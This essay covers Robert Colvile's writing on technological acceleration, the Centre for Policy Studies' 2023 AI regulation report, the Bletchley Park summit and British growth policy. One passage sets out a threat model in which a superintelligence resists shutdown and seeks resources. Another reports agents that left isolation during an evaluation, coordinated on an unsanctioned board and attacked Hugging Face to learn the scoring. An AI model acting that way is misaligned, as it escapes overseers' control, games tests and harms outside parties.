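# Robert Colvile on AI, technological acceleration and reforming the British state

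## Robert Colvile and The Great Acceleration

Robert Colvile is a British journalist and political commentator who ran the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS), a centre-right think tank in London, from 2017 to 2026. He wrote *The Great Acceleration: How the World is Getting Faster, Faster* (2016), a popular book about technology and the pace of life. Under him, the CPS joined the British debate on artificial intelligence with a 2023 report on regulation. The book is an earlier guide to how he thinks about technological change, and is his own work.

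Colvile spent his first decade in journalism at The Daily Telegraph, where he ended up running the comment pages, and then became BuzzFeed UK's first news director, according to *Who I Am*, a page on his website. He went freelance, published *The Great Acceleration* and took charge of CapX, the CPS's comment website, before moving to the CPS itself after the 2017 election. In 2019 he took leave to write the Conservative election manifesto with Munira Mirza and Rachel Wolf. His weekly Sunday Times column began in June 2020.

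Colvile is no longer director of the CPS, though many biographies still call him that. In July, The Spectator's *Liam Halligan to run Thatcher's think tank* (2026) reported that Colvile was stepping down but would stay involved. By October, City AM's *Liam Halligan* author page listed Halligan, an economist and newspaper columnist, as director. In March 2026, the Civitas Institute's *Robert Colvile*, a biography from a research centre at the University of Texas, listed him as CapX's editor-in-chief and a Sunday Times columnist, and there is no sign that he has given up either post.

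Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded the CPS in 1974 to argue for free markets against the Keynesian consensus. It favours low taxes and a small state, and has long had ties to the Conservative Party. It does not disclose its donors, and Transparify, which rates think tanks on openness, called it "highly opaque" in 2016. Colvile advises the JCB Group, which makes construction machinery. He apparently took that role in 2021, according to House Builder's *Robert Colvile*. He also sits on the advisory board of PricedOut, a campaign for affordable housing. CapX publishes many outside contributors, so an article there does not necessarily reflect Colvile's opinions.

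### What is speeding up, and why

"The great acceleration" is Colvile's name for the quickening of daily life, markets, media and politics. In an article about the book for IBTimes UK, he wrote that scientists from California State University measured the pace of life in roughly 30 cities in the early 1990s, and that the pace had risen when the British Council repeated the exercise some fifteen years later. He adds that people talk faster, take up social trends sooner and put up with less delay. His later BBC article, *The surprising upsides of an accelerating world* (2017), also cites the length of shots in Hollywood films. The city measurements are the best of this evidence because they do not depend on how hurried people say they feel, but two surveys fifteen years apart only weakly support a trend.

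The publisher's description of *The Great Acceleration*, reproduced on the bookseller NHBS's website, attributes the acceleration to Silicon Valley's cult of disruption, the advance of technology, and a human appetite for novelty and convenience. The first is a business habit of releasing products early and displacing established companies. Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", sums up this habit, and Steven Poole quotes it in *Fast and furious* (2016), his review of the book in The Spectator. Technology contributes mostly by making communication cheaper and more constant, above all through the phone.

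Colvile's argument rests mainly on this appetite, and he cites experiments to show how strong it is. In 2003, researchers asked 220 students to go without their phones for 72 hours, and three managed it. In another study, more than half the participants disliked sitting alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes. The researchers then repeated the test with a button that delivered an unpleasant electric shock. A quarter of the women and two-thirds of the men pressed it, according to an article Colvile wrote for the Guardian, which Gulf News reprinted as *Life is speeding up*.

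He concludes from this that nobody is likely to slow things down. He wrote for the BBC that people complain about speed "almost boastfully" and then pick the faster option whenever they have the choice. On its page for the American edition of *The Great Acceleration*, Macmillan promises an explanation of why people are unlikely to be able to slow down "or even want to". If that is right, a government that tried to slow things down would be working against its own voters' habits as well as a few technology companies.

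Colvile borrows from the writer Nicholas Carr the idea that the internet is a perfect trap for attention, and calls the mobile phone its perfect delivery system. But if the phone is a trap, people's constant use of it is poor evidence that it serves them. Someone who would rather take an electric shock than sit quietly for a quarter of an hour is not clearly expressing a considered preference. Individual choices also don't show that people want the collective result. An employee who answers email at midnight because her colleagues do has not chosen an office in which everyone does so. Colvile's own BBC article gives a similar example from a survey of 7,331 American workers. More than half had not taken all their holiday, most often because they dreaded the pile of work that would be waiting.

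### Why he expects gains

On his website, Colvile says the process described in *The Great Acceleration* will "make all of our lives better" and that it also "brings extraordinary turbulence in its wake". According to Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book for a popular-science blog, each chapter first lays out the alarming effects of speed on some part of life and then explains why the benefits outweigh them.

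Part of Colvile's case is historical. Critics once complained that the telegraph spread frivolous gossip. They also warned that criminals would use the railway to move from town to town, and that bicycles would give women "bicycle face" and tempt unmarried couples into the countryside. The public took up all these inventions anyway, because they made life better. Colvile calls this pattern "moral panic but material progress".

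He can also point to some research. A 1999 paper by the psychologists Robert Levine and Ara Norenzayan found that people in faster-paced communities tend to be more productive and to report greater wellbeing. Another paper found that life speeds up in big cities because people there deal with one another more often, which speeds up innovation and wealth creation. These are correlations, and causation could easily run the other way, with prosperous places attracting ambitious people who walk fast. Colvile is also not quite consistent about the effects on health. For IBTimes UK he listed better health among the things that go with a faster life, but in the BBC article he conceded that a faster pace goes with more stress and that people who work longer hours have a higher risk of stroke.

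He thinks people can learn to manage these costs. He recommends proper sleep, short spells of meditation, muted notifications and no phones at the kitchen table. He also expects life to divide into fast and slow parts instead of speeding up uniformly, and he gives decent examples. The internet is full of lists and cat videos, yet readers still buy 700-page novels and viewers watch long, sophisticated television dramas.

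Remedies such as meditation and better sleep may be enough for a distracted office worker, but they do little for somebody who has lost their job, as Colvile recognises. The Guardian article contains the most careful version of his thesis, that the benefits of acceleration are "wide but often diffuse", such as pennies off the cost of a share deal, while the drawbacks "can be sharp and personal", such as a child bullied online or a job automated out of existence. This is hard to reconcile with the promise on his website that all lives will improve. Society can gain overall while particular people lose badly, and the remedies he offers don't transfer any of the gains to them.

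### The flash crash

The publisher's description of *The Great Acceleration* opens with the words "flash crashes", which are collapses in market prices that largely reverse within minutes. They show better than email does what speed can do to a whole system. Colvile's articles about the book mention financial markets only in passing, so the detail has to come from people who studied the most famous case.

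At 2.42 on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was down a little more than 300 points on the day. Over the next five minutes it lost more than 600 further points, leaving it down 998.5 at 2.47. Some prices rose sharply instead. A share in Apple went from $250 to over $100,000, according to PERC's review of Donald MacKenzie's book *Trading at the Speed of Light*. By three o'clock much of the market was back where it had been at lunchtime.

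Five months after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, traced it to one sale. According to World Finance's *Flash and burn*, the regulator reported that a mutual fund in Kansas City had placed a very large order to sell stock-market futures on a Chicago exchange. (A future is a contract to trade something later at a price fixed now.) A large sale always pushes the price down somewhat, but how far depends on how other traders react. By 2010 high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, accounted for perhaps half of all trading.

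*Crashes and high frequency trading*, a review for the British government, explains how a fall in prices can feed on itself. Many trading strategies are pro-cyclical, meaning that they sell when prices drop. Each sale lowers the price further and triggers more selling, and because firms crowd into similar strategies, many programs sell at once. The fall can also spread between markets. Futures in Chicago and shares in New York represent the same companies, so a program that trades one against the other carries the fall across. Human dealers working by telephone did the same in earlier crashes, but they were slower, so between rounds of selling somebody had time to ask whether there was any news, and perhaps to start buying.

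So the review treats flash crashes as an old kind of crash that now happens faster, and adds that no level of technology will cure the crowding. This qualifies Colvile's thesis a little, because speed took away the time in which people might have stopped the herd but did not create the herd itself.

The official account, that the Kansas City order was the cause, failed to convince informed observers, many of whom blamed high-frequency trading itself, as the London Review of Books' *Scalpers Inc* reports. More than a year after the crash, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England reviewed the competing theories in *The race to zero* and concluded that "there is no clear explanation". In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of manipulating the market with spoof orders, which a trader places to mislead others and means to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following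 year. In a lecture that the magazine cs4fn wrote up, the computer scientist Dave Cliff drew the more general lesson that trading programs can go wrong when conditions differ only slightly, in the wrong way, from those they have run in before.

The British review predicted more such crashes in more markets. One happened six months after Colvile's book was published, when the pound fell 9 per cent in 40 seconds on 7 October 2016 (Prospect, *What is causing flash crashes?*, 2016).

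In finance, as in politics, Colvile prefers regulation to forcing a sudden slowdown, according to Poole. The remedy Mary Schapiro favoured as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission fits that description fairly well. It was an automatic mechanism that would pause or limit trading when prices moved too far too fast, and leave it at full speed the rest of the time. The 2010 crash also did less lasting harm than a slow one might have, since prices recovered as quickly as they fell. But Clegg singled out finance as a chapter where the optimistic ending failed to resolve the worries raised before it, and thought that a financial system "pretty much out of human control" ought to frighten people.

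### Government, jobs and AI

Colvile's main complaint about politics is how politicians use their time. In Poole's account of the chapter, rolling news encourages them to spend their days supplying soundbites for media gossip. On the positive side, online petitions may strengthen democracy, and governments can save a great deal of money on failed computer contracts by employing their own "agile" developers, small teams that build software in stages and correct it as they go. The last point concerns state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, and is the part of the book closest to Colvile's later concerns.

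In the closing pages of *The Great Acceleration*, Colvile writes that it will take far-seeing, imaginative leaders to ensure that "techno-Utopia for the few does not become dystopia for the many," a line quoted in the Kirkus Reviews notice of the book. His optimism therefore depends on such leaders, but if the news cycle leaves politicians no time to think, as his chapter on politics suggests, it is not clear where they will come from.

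Colvile's articles from the period discuss automation mainly in terms of its effect on jobs. The Guardian piece cites Oxford University researchers who examined more than 700 occupations and found 47 per cent of jobs susceptible to automation. Colvile argued that men would lose most of these jobs. He reasoned that computers were good at a specific range of repeated tasks but not so good at reading emotions or coping with the unpredictable, so drivers and construction workers were more at risk than nurses and teachers. That was a fair description of software in 2016, but it no longer describes AI and can't support a forecast of which jobs are safe.

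By 2017 he was writing about AI by name. He told BBC readers that software could sift thousands of pages of legal documents and pick out the important parts, and that it had cut the time needed to produce one kind of document for a bank from about three hours to three minutes. He expected the "remaining lawyers" to move on to more complex and valuable work, but said little about the others. He had some reason for optimism, since machines had already taken over a lot of dull or dangerous labour. Cranes unload cargo that stevedores used to carry, and only between 1 and 4 per cent of workers across the EU were in "arduous" or "hazardous" jobs. But the book is apparently more pessimistic about employment. Clegg reports that Colvile expects a squeezed middle in every field, with a few giants, a great many minnows and a massive loss of good mid-range jobs. Software could both make legal documents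 cheaper and reduce the number of mid-range lawyers, and the law-firm example does not show which effect is larger.

His articles on the book contain nothing on catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or even human extinction.

### The objections

Reviewers mostly liked the book, though some doubted its thesis. Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, praised it as "ultimately optimistic". Colvile later helped to write Johnson's manifesto when he was prime minister. A columnist in The Independent's *It's official* agreed with the thesis, citing being able to do a weekly shop for six in 12 minutes.

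Poole called the book "excellently researched" but doubted its central metaphor, because people in the late nineteenth century already said that everyone was in a hurry and that the art of conversation was dying. He took his examples from an xkcd cartoon, *The Pace of Modern Life* (2013), which collects such complaints, including an 1884 medical journal's regret that modern business is "always in a hurry". Colvile almost certainly saw this objection, since he tells the same kind of story about bicycles and the telegraph to show that worrying about a technology doesn't prove it does harm. That is fair, but the same history shows that people's sense of being rushed isn't evidence enough that life has sped up. He needs measurements for that, so his argument again depends on those of the pace of life in 30 cities.

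Poole's second and better objection was that Colvile may have mistaken an unusual decade, which brought the iPhone, Facebook, Twitter and Uber, for a permanent trend. The book itself contains a reason to think so. Colvile accepts that network effects, by which a service gains value as more people join it, gave these companies monopoly power very quickly, and a monopolist has less reason to keep disrupting. None of his articles on the book deals with this.

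Library Journal's review of *The Great Acceleration* dismissed it as "a muddled quilt of popular works". Kirkus's reviewer found little that James Gleick had not said 17 years earlier in *Faster*, but valued the record of what had changed since. Clegg compared the style to Malcolm Gladwell's and found the rapid examples overwhelming, but credited Colvile with acknowledging his sources much better than Gladwell does. Colvile's many examples also do not necessarily measure the same thing. Judy Wajcman (2008) had already reviewed the empirical research on technology and time in *Life in the fast lane?*, and concluded that time pressure has several dimensions and that mobile phones do not simply accelerate life. Colvile partly concedes this when he describes fast and slow as diverging. That claim also makes his thesis harder to test, because both a ten-second video and a box set watched over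 a whole weekend count as evidence for it.

The most direct challenge came four years later from the geographer Danny Dorling, whose book *Slowdown* (2020) is subtitled *The End of the Great Acceleration*. In *The Pace of Change*, a post for his publisher, Dorling (2020) questioned the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau's claim at Davos that the pace of change had never been so fast and would never be so slow again. He asked readers to consider whether more really was being invented every year.

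Dorling and Colvile are partly talking about different things. Dorling uses "great acceleration" as environmental scientists do, to mean the steep rise after 1950 in population, energy use, transport and economic output, along with its effects on the planet. Growth in several of these has been slowing. World population grew fastest in the 1960s, and Brunel University's *The great acceleration* notes that falling fertility means the number of humans will peak this century, perhaps in twenty years or so. None of this contradicts Colvile, who writes about the pace of ordinary activities such as walking, trading shares or reading the news, which can keep increasing while birth rates fall.

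Colvile and Dorling do disagree about innovation. Colvile lists more innovation as a benefit of a faster life, while Dorling doubts that its rate is rising at all. Colvile shows that fast cities produce more inventions than slow ones, but this is little evidence that the world produces more each year than it did in, say, 1960, which is the comparison Dorling cares about. The rapid progress of AI since 2020 supports Colvile in that field, but a single technology cannot settle a dispute about the general rate.

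## The 2023 report on AI regulation and the Bletchley Park summit

Colvile did not discuss catastrophic risk in his articles about his book, but by 2023 it had become an issue for prime ministers. In March of that year Elon Musk and more than 1,000 technology researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI, fearing that an arms race between laboratories would get out of control. In the same week the British government published a white paper on regulation, saying it hoped to "turbocharge growth" and make Britain a "global AI superpower". The Oxford Internet Institute compared the two and said the government had "a very different perspective".

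The CPS agreed with the government about regulation but was more dismissive of the danger from AI than the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was. It published its report on 12 October 2023, three weeks before Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Matthew Feeney wrote the report while Colvile was director of the CPS.

### British and European rules in 2023

*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) recounts how ministers promised a "proportionate and pro-innovation regulatory framework" in the white paper. In practice this meant light-touch regulation. Ministers proposed no dedicated AI law and left each existing regulator to deal with AI in its own field. For example, the data protection regulator would look at how a system handled personal information, and the medicines regulator at AI in medical devices.

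The European Union was meanwhile negotiating its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans uses with unacceptable risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk ones, which include software that screens job applicants. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* that Britain was "swimming against the tide". He thought its light-touch policy was inadequate, particularly for the public sector's own use of AI.

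Each system has an obvious weakness. Existing regulators know their industries and can change their guidance quickly, but each covers only part of what a general-purpose model does when it writes code, gives medical advice and drafts contracts. The European law gives companies one set of duties across the bloc, but legislators had to decide in advance which uses were dangerous while the technology was changing every few months.

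### Feeney's case

Feeney, the CPS's head of technology and innovation, had previously worked on how new technologies affect civil liberties at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he challenged the common warnings that AI would upend economies, disrupt democratic institutions or even destroy civilisations. The CPS was blunter when it announced the report in a post under Josh Coupland's name, calling "sci-fi narratives about the destructive potential of AI" popular but "overblown".

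Feeney accepted that AI could cause harm and that some safety regulation was necessary, and he asked the government for a "grown-up and proportionate attitude" that weighed the harms against very large benefits. He warned that ministers could stifle innovation and damage Sunak's ambition to make Britain a hub for the industry if they over-regulated new uses of AI.

This argument is reasonable for most harms from software. If a bank's lending program treats some customers unfairly, a regulator can fine the bank, the bank can compensate the customers, and engineers can correct the program. A government that waits for evidence loses little and may avoid a bad law. The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because nobody can reverse an extinction, so even a small probability of one might justify considerable expense. Feeney's conclusion therefore depends on that probability being very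 low. The idea is familiar from science fiction, but that isn't evidence for or against it.

His main principle was that Britain should lead its international partners towards an approach which "tackles the use of technology rather than the technology itself". He gave the example of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video of real people. On this view, the law should punish someone who uses a deepfake to defraud a pensioner or smear a candidate, but leave alone the software that made it, which a film studio might use innocently. The principle is also his answer to at least part of the worry about disinformation.

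Feeney's principle works only partly as an objection to the European approach, though, because the EU AI Act's four levels also mostly classify uses. The same language model can face heavy duties when an employer uses it to rank job applicants and almost none when a teenager uses it to plan a holiday. The European negotiators did depart from the principle by adding duties for the developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used them. His complaint applies to those duties. Against the rest of the Act, he needed to argue that its duties were too heavy or covered too many uses, and the warning about stifled innovation is an argument of that kind.

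Feeney also proposed a safety charter and prediction markets as consumer-friendly ways to improve safety and calm public concern. The charter would presumably be a set of public commitments for developers to sign. It would be cheap and quick to introduce, but it would do least about careless developers, who could decline to sign.

Prediction markets are the more original suggestion. People trade contracts that pay, for example, £1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 10p, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is higher can profit by buying, which moves the price towards what well-informed people believe. A market on whether an AI system will cause a serious accident at a hospital next year could give the public useful information, and would cost the taxpayer very little.

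A market would provide almost no information about the risk of extinction, because a trader who correctly bet on extinction could never collect. The price would stay near zero however serious the danger was. Markets in smaller warning signs, such as an AI system escaping from a test, would avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to decide what to do when the price rose.

### Where Connor Axiotes differed

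Feeney twice discussed these questions on CapX's podcast. In *AI-pocalypse now?*, recorded soon after the call for a pause, he discussed the history of AI and whether a superintelligent system might make humanity obsolete. The episode also covered job losses and disinformation, which CapX introduced as the "more prosaic and immediate concern".

In the second episode, CapX's *The big AI debate*, Colvile appeared with Connor Axiotes, who led on risk policy at the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank. CapX complained of a "false dichotomy" between doomers and utopians. One of the guests, whom CapX does not name, said that talking about "AI policy" was about as useful as talking about "electricity policy". Axiotes wanted AI regulated in a similar way to power stations, though the electricity comparison also sounds like support for regulating particular uses, since a kettle and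 an electric fence raise different problems.

He set out his view in a paper for the Adam Smith Institute. Axiotes and Bolland (2023) start from the fact that the engineers who build large language models do not understand the models' inner workings well. They then consider a future superintelligence, a system better than people at every cognitive task, which might pursue goals of its own. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. One with slightly wrong goals could therefore come into conflict with the people who controlled its resources and off switch, even if nobody had designed it to be hostile.

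They add that tens of thousands of researchers were working to make AI more capable, while fewer than 300 were working directly on making it safe. They admit the ratio is crude. Only a reader who already accepts that the danger is serious would see it as evidence of neglect, and Feeney did not accept that.

Axiotes and Bolland wanted outside experts to carry out compulsory audits of the largest and riskiest training runs, the long computations in which developers build a model. They also wanted an international agency for AI, with Britain in a leading role, and a joint statement by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on keeping autonomous AI away from nuclear weapons facilities. The audits would examine the technology itself before anyone has used it, which governments should avoid under Feeney's principle.

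The two think tanks held similar views on most other matters. Axiotes and Bolland thought nearly 99 per cent of AI models were harmless, and called for lower corporation tax, building on the green belt, more visas for skilled workers and a "permissive regulatory regime". They also proposed that private firms do some of the regulating. So the think tanks disagreed about a handful of very powerful systems, and a supporter of free markets could take either side.

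They were also somewhat more cautious about employment than about AI in general. They expected people who lost their jobs to retrain and find others, and cited research in which AI tools helped workers resolve 14 per cent more customer queries per hour on average. But in case retraining failed, they asked the government to trial a universal basic income and a negative income tax, which both guarantee people money without work.

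CapX discussed jobs again in a live episode in 2026, with Louis Mosley of the software company Palantir and Tom Westgarth of the chip designer Fractile. Mosley said that anyone claiming certainty about jobs was lying. CapX called one possibility a "collar flip", in which "the barista outlasts the barrister". Colvile had expected nearly the reverse in 2016, when he thought drivers and builders had most to fear.

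### Sunak and the summit

Sunak spoke about AI at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, two weeks after the CPS had called destructive narratives about AI overblown. He raised the possibility of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence, which could lead to extinction. James Heale (2023) wrote in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that "Dr Doom" seemed an apt nickname at certain points. But Sunak also said in the speech that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", a line Freddie Hayward (2023) quoted in *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*.

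He therefore agreed with Axiotes about the danger and with Feeney about the law. A minister who believes that AI could be catastrophic, but that nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, has some reason to fund research into measuring it before writing a law. Delaying the law becomes hard to defend if the research goes on for years and no rules follow.

Free-market commentators preferred the second half of the speech. Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs praised Sunak for not rushing to regulate, and warned that precautionary over-regulation could make Britain an AI backwater. Hayward thought voters were more cautious than the prime minister and that Labour's preference for regulation better reflected their mood.

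Representatives of 28 countries met AI companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, the countries agreed to support scientific research into AI safety, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Sunak also announced a commitment to state-backed testing of models before release, Isabel Hardman reported in *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*. A new AI Safety Institute would do Britain's share of that testing. The government wanted it ready for the next generation of models, including those due the following year, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*.

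Feeney had presented the summit as an opportunity for Britain to lead on AI regulation and to show the industry that it was welcome. The summit went well diplomatically. According to Matthew Gill in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman and Musk all attended, and Sunak handled the potential row over inviting China, though Gill doubted that voters would notice. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, thought that "for all the carping" the summit had moved the world forward on safety. Hardman was less enthusiastic, noting that Sunak had to acknowledge that Britain would not lead the world on AI safety and regulation.

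The institute was the most durable result. Benedict Macon-Cooney of the Tony Blair Institute pointed out in City AM (*AI will produce Britain's first trillion-pound company*) that the United States, Singapore and Canada took up the idea. The institute also departed from the CPS's advice, because officials who test a model before release are examining the technology rather than its use. Developers took part voluntarily, however, so Britain still had none of the AI legislation that Feeney opposed.

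### Colvile's own statements

No statement by Colvile from 2023 to 2026 on catastrophic risk, Sunak's AI policy, the summit or AI regulation has been found, though many of his columns are behind a paywall. None of the articles that The Spectator lists under his name from those years is about AI risk or regulation. An older piece listed there, "Dancing with robots", opens with a Google network that learned to recognise cats from ten million YouTube images. Colvile wrote in it that AI was spreading gradually and promised better medical diagnoses, better recipes and "better lives". The piece has the same cheerful tone as *The Great Acceleration*, but it doesn't show what he thought about the risk of extinction a decade later.

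In his City AM article, Macon-Cooney replied to a complaint in the Sunday Times that Sunak had spent too much time on AI when "there isn't a single vote in it". He does not name the critic, and the only link to Colvile is that Colvile writes for that newspaper. Feeney's report does not show what Colvile thought either, since a director can publish work without sharing every judgement in it.

### The arguments in 2026

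In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. This is evidence against Feeney's report, because AI systems slipping out of their developer's control is no longer only science fiction. The episode was nowhere near a catastrophe, however, so it cannot show that extinction is likely.

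The incident is also awkward for the principle of regulating use. A law against misusing AI needs a person who misuses it, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The only obvious party to hold responsible is the developer, and Axiotes and Bolland wanted developers to be scrutinised. But their remedy has a weakness too. The agents broke out during a test, so more testing of dangerous models would create more opportunities for such accidents unless the testers contained the models much better.

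An amendment to the EU AI Act came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay partly supports Feeney's warning that heavy rules written early would prove difficult in practice. However, most of the postponed duties apply to particular uses of AI, and he preferred that kind of rule in principle. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people. Feeney had named deepfakes as a case for regulating use, but European legislators prohibited the tool as well.

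Britain still has no dedicated AI law, three years and two changes of prime minister after Bletchley. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Evie Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026). A Labour minister seemed to have adopted the CPS's position, and his refusal supports Feeney's conclusion.

Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. If he is right about copyright, Britain has accidentally prohibited the technology itself and is far from being the welcoming hub that Feeney wanted. Such a ban also wouldn't protect anyone in Britain from a model trained in California.

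Breese reports growing pressure on the government to legislate for the most advanced systems. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to put AI "center stage" and develop a global code. Chatham House, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), wants that presidency to produce global guardrails against losing control of AI, and thinks Britain will need the support of both the United States and China. Feeney also wanted Britain to lead other countries, so he might welcome the ambition. But Burnham's government is now under pressure to address a danger that the CPS called overblown.

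## Economic growth, the state and Labour's AI plan

Ministers from both main parties have put off an AI law partly because they hope AI will make Britain richer. Colvile has apparently said little about AI since 2017, but he has argued at length that growth matters and that British politicians obstruct it. Labour's AI plan of January 2025 is a useful test of those arguments because it depends on planning permission, cheap electricity and flexible regulation, which are among the CPS's main concerns.

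### Growth as a moral question

In *The morality of growth*, Colvile argues that the ceiling on British growth has been falling for decades, and that the problem is much older than most people think. He wrote the essay as director of the CPS, and a version had appeared on CapX by January 2023.

A growth ceiling is roughly the rate at which an economy can keep growing once it has recovered from a recession and most people who want work have it. It depends on investment, skills and better ways of doing things, so a government cannot raise it for long by cutting interest rates or spending more. If the ceiling was already falling before the financial crisis of 2008, where many accounts of Britain's stagnation begin, the crisis and the austerity that followed can't be the whole explanation.

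Colvile puts part of the blame on politicians and chief executives who failed to defend the need for growth. He thinks they pay lip service to it but won't do what it requires. This is plausible but hard to test. Growth has also slowed since the 1970s in most other rich countries, whose politicians held quite different views, and ageing populations probably explain some of the slowdown.

His moral argument is clearer. He made it in a newspaper column in September 2022, as Liz Truss became prime minister. Marginal Revolution's *Will the British government remain stubbornly attached to this idea?* (2022), posted on the blog co-written by the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes the passage. Colvile wrote that refusing planning permission or over-regulating a business punishes "everyone else around us" as well as our future selves, but is easy to do because it "seems like a victimless crime". When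 a council turns down a block of flats, the neighbours who objected know they have won, but the people who would have lived there never find out what they missed. The column applies to politics his 2016 point that the benefits of acceleration are diffuse and its harms sharp, and it explains rather well why governments that say they want growth keep blocking it.

The column also praised Truss for telling an interviewer that growing the economy "benefits everyone". She lost office within two months, after her unfunded tax cuts caused turmoil in the bond market. This does not refute Colvile's moral point, but that point does not show which policies produce growth. A minister who is sure that growth is virtuous may too easily accept a policy just because it is labelled pro-growth.

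The essay's main target is "degrowth", the idea that rich societies should deliberately shrink the material size of their economies. In a passage reproduced by the blogger akhaart (2023) in *Pulling up drawbridge*, Colvile called it "one of the most purely wicked ideas" of recent years because people who have always lived in comfort are asking others to have less. The charge is fair against anyone who would hold back poor countries, but weaker against the many degrowth campaigners who want only rich countries to consume less. Colvile accepts that mainstream politicians have not adopted the idea, though he thinks it is seeping into politics and business. He had been just as hostile to Danny Dorling's *Slowdown*, which welcomes a slower world as good for the planet and the economy. In a review for The Spectator, he called it "a very strange book indeed" and evidence that the modern left had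 reached an intellectual dead end.

A better argument in Colvile's essay is that a society without growth is "politically far more fragile", especially when younger people stop expecting the rising prosperity their parents and grandparents had. In an economy that isn't growing, one group can gain only if another loses, and elections become fights over who gets what. A reader who doubts that growth makes people happier could still accept this.

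The essay is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a faster life goes with more innovation and wealth. On his own account, Britain's growth ceiling was falling during the same decades in which smartphones and the internet were speeding everything up. Either bad policy cancelled out the gains from technology, or the technology made life quicker without making the country much richer, which would be closer to Dorling's view. In the case of AI, a government that removes the obstacles can expect a large reward if the first explanation is right, but may only make life faster without ending the stagnation if the second is.

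### What he and the CPS want from the state

Colvile clearly prefers the first explanation, and planning is his best example. In the passage that akhaart reproduces, he cites Cowen's book *The Complacent Class*, which puts the cost of American planning restrictions at almost 10 per cent of GDP. The restrictions limit housing in the most productive cities. Ambitious workers can't afford to move there, so they stay in places where they produce less. Colvile thinks these problems are arguably far worse in Britain, but he infers this from Britain's weaker economic performance, which could have several other causes.

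CPS staff and outside authors worked out the details while he was director. Smart Thinking, a website that collects think-tank research, summarises their reports on its *Centre for Policy Studies* page. One found that Britain was 6.5 million homes short compared with similar European countries. *Accelerating Infrastructure* argued that infrastructure is much harder to build than it used to be, and *A Cheaper Route to Net Zero* blamed outdated regulations for high energy bills and offered twenty cheap ways to reduce them. After the October 2024 Budget, the CPS warned that state spending would reach £1.5 trillion by 2029/30.

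Colvile wrote *The Future of Regulation* with Tom Clougherty. They went line by line through the official impact assessments for more than 3,000 pieces of legislation and proposed ways to reduce the burden of regulation. An impact assessment is a department's own estimate of a new law's costs and benefits. The method is strong because ministers can hardly dismiss their own departments' figures. But officials write the assessments before they know how a law will work, and a company's paperwork is easier to price than an accident the law prevents. The total for costs is therefore likely to be more reliable than the total for benefits, and comparing the two may make regulation look worse than it is.

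Colvile presents his programme as Thatcherite. In *The Responsible Society*, a CPS paper, he offers "A Thatcherite agenda for the 21st century", and his Spectator article for Margaret Thatcher's centenary in 2025 ran under a headline about Thatcherism showing how Britain "can go right". An earlier review there was headlined "Unless the Treasury is tamed, there's no solution to Britain's problems". Thatcher's governments are best remembered for selling state industries and cutting back what the state did. Getting a power line approved is a different problem, because private companies already own the lines and need a quick decision from the state, which takes competent planners and engineers. Shrinking the state does not automatically speed up its decisions. Colvile seemed to see this in 2016, when he wanted government to employ its own software developers.

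The CPS's work on AI in these years mostly covered other subjects. Matthew Feeney, who wrote its 2023 report on AI, argued in *Regulating for Growth* that an overzealous and antiquated attitude to new technologies was holding back Britain's ambition to be a "tech superpower". In *The Politics of AI*, the New Zealand-based academic David Rozado reported a left-leaning bias in popular language models. This matters more now that civil servants draft documents with such models, because the bias could enter official advice without anyone intending it.

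No recent statement by Colvile on AI in government, or on how AI will affect productivity and jobs, has come to light. The CPS has calculated that employing a full-time worker on the minimum wage would cost a business £2,367 more than in 2024. Higher labour costs give employers more reason to buy software instead of hiring, although the summary of the CPS report does not mention AI.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

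Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. Its 50 recommendations, drawn up with the help of the technology investor Matt Clifford, covered data centres, public data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Its best-known measure was the creation of AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up planning permission and power connections for data centres. Three companies promised £14 billion of investment at the launch (Horton, 2025, *UK Government promises to revolutionise public services through AI*). Ministers also cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 per cent a year, worth an average of up to £47 billion annually. Both figures are upper limits that assume Britain adopts AI fully.

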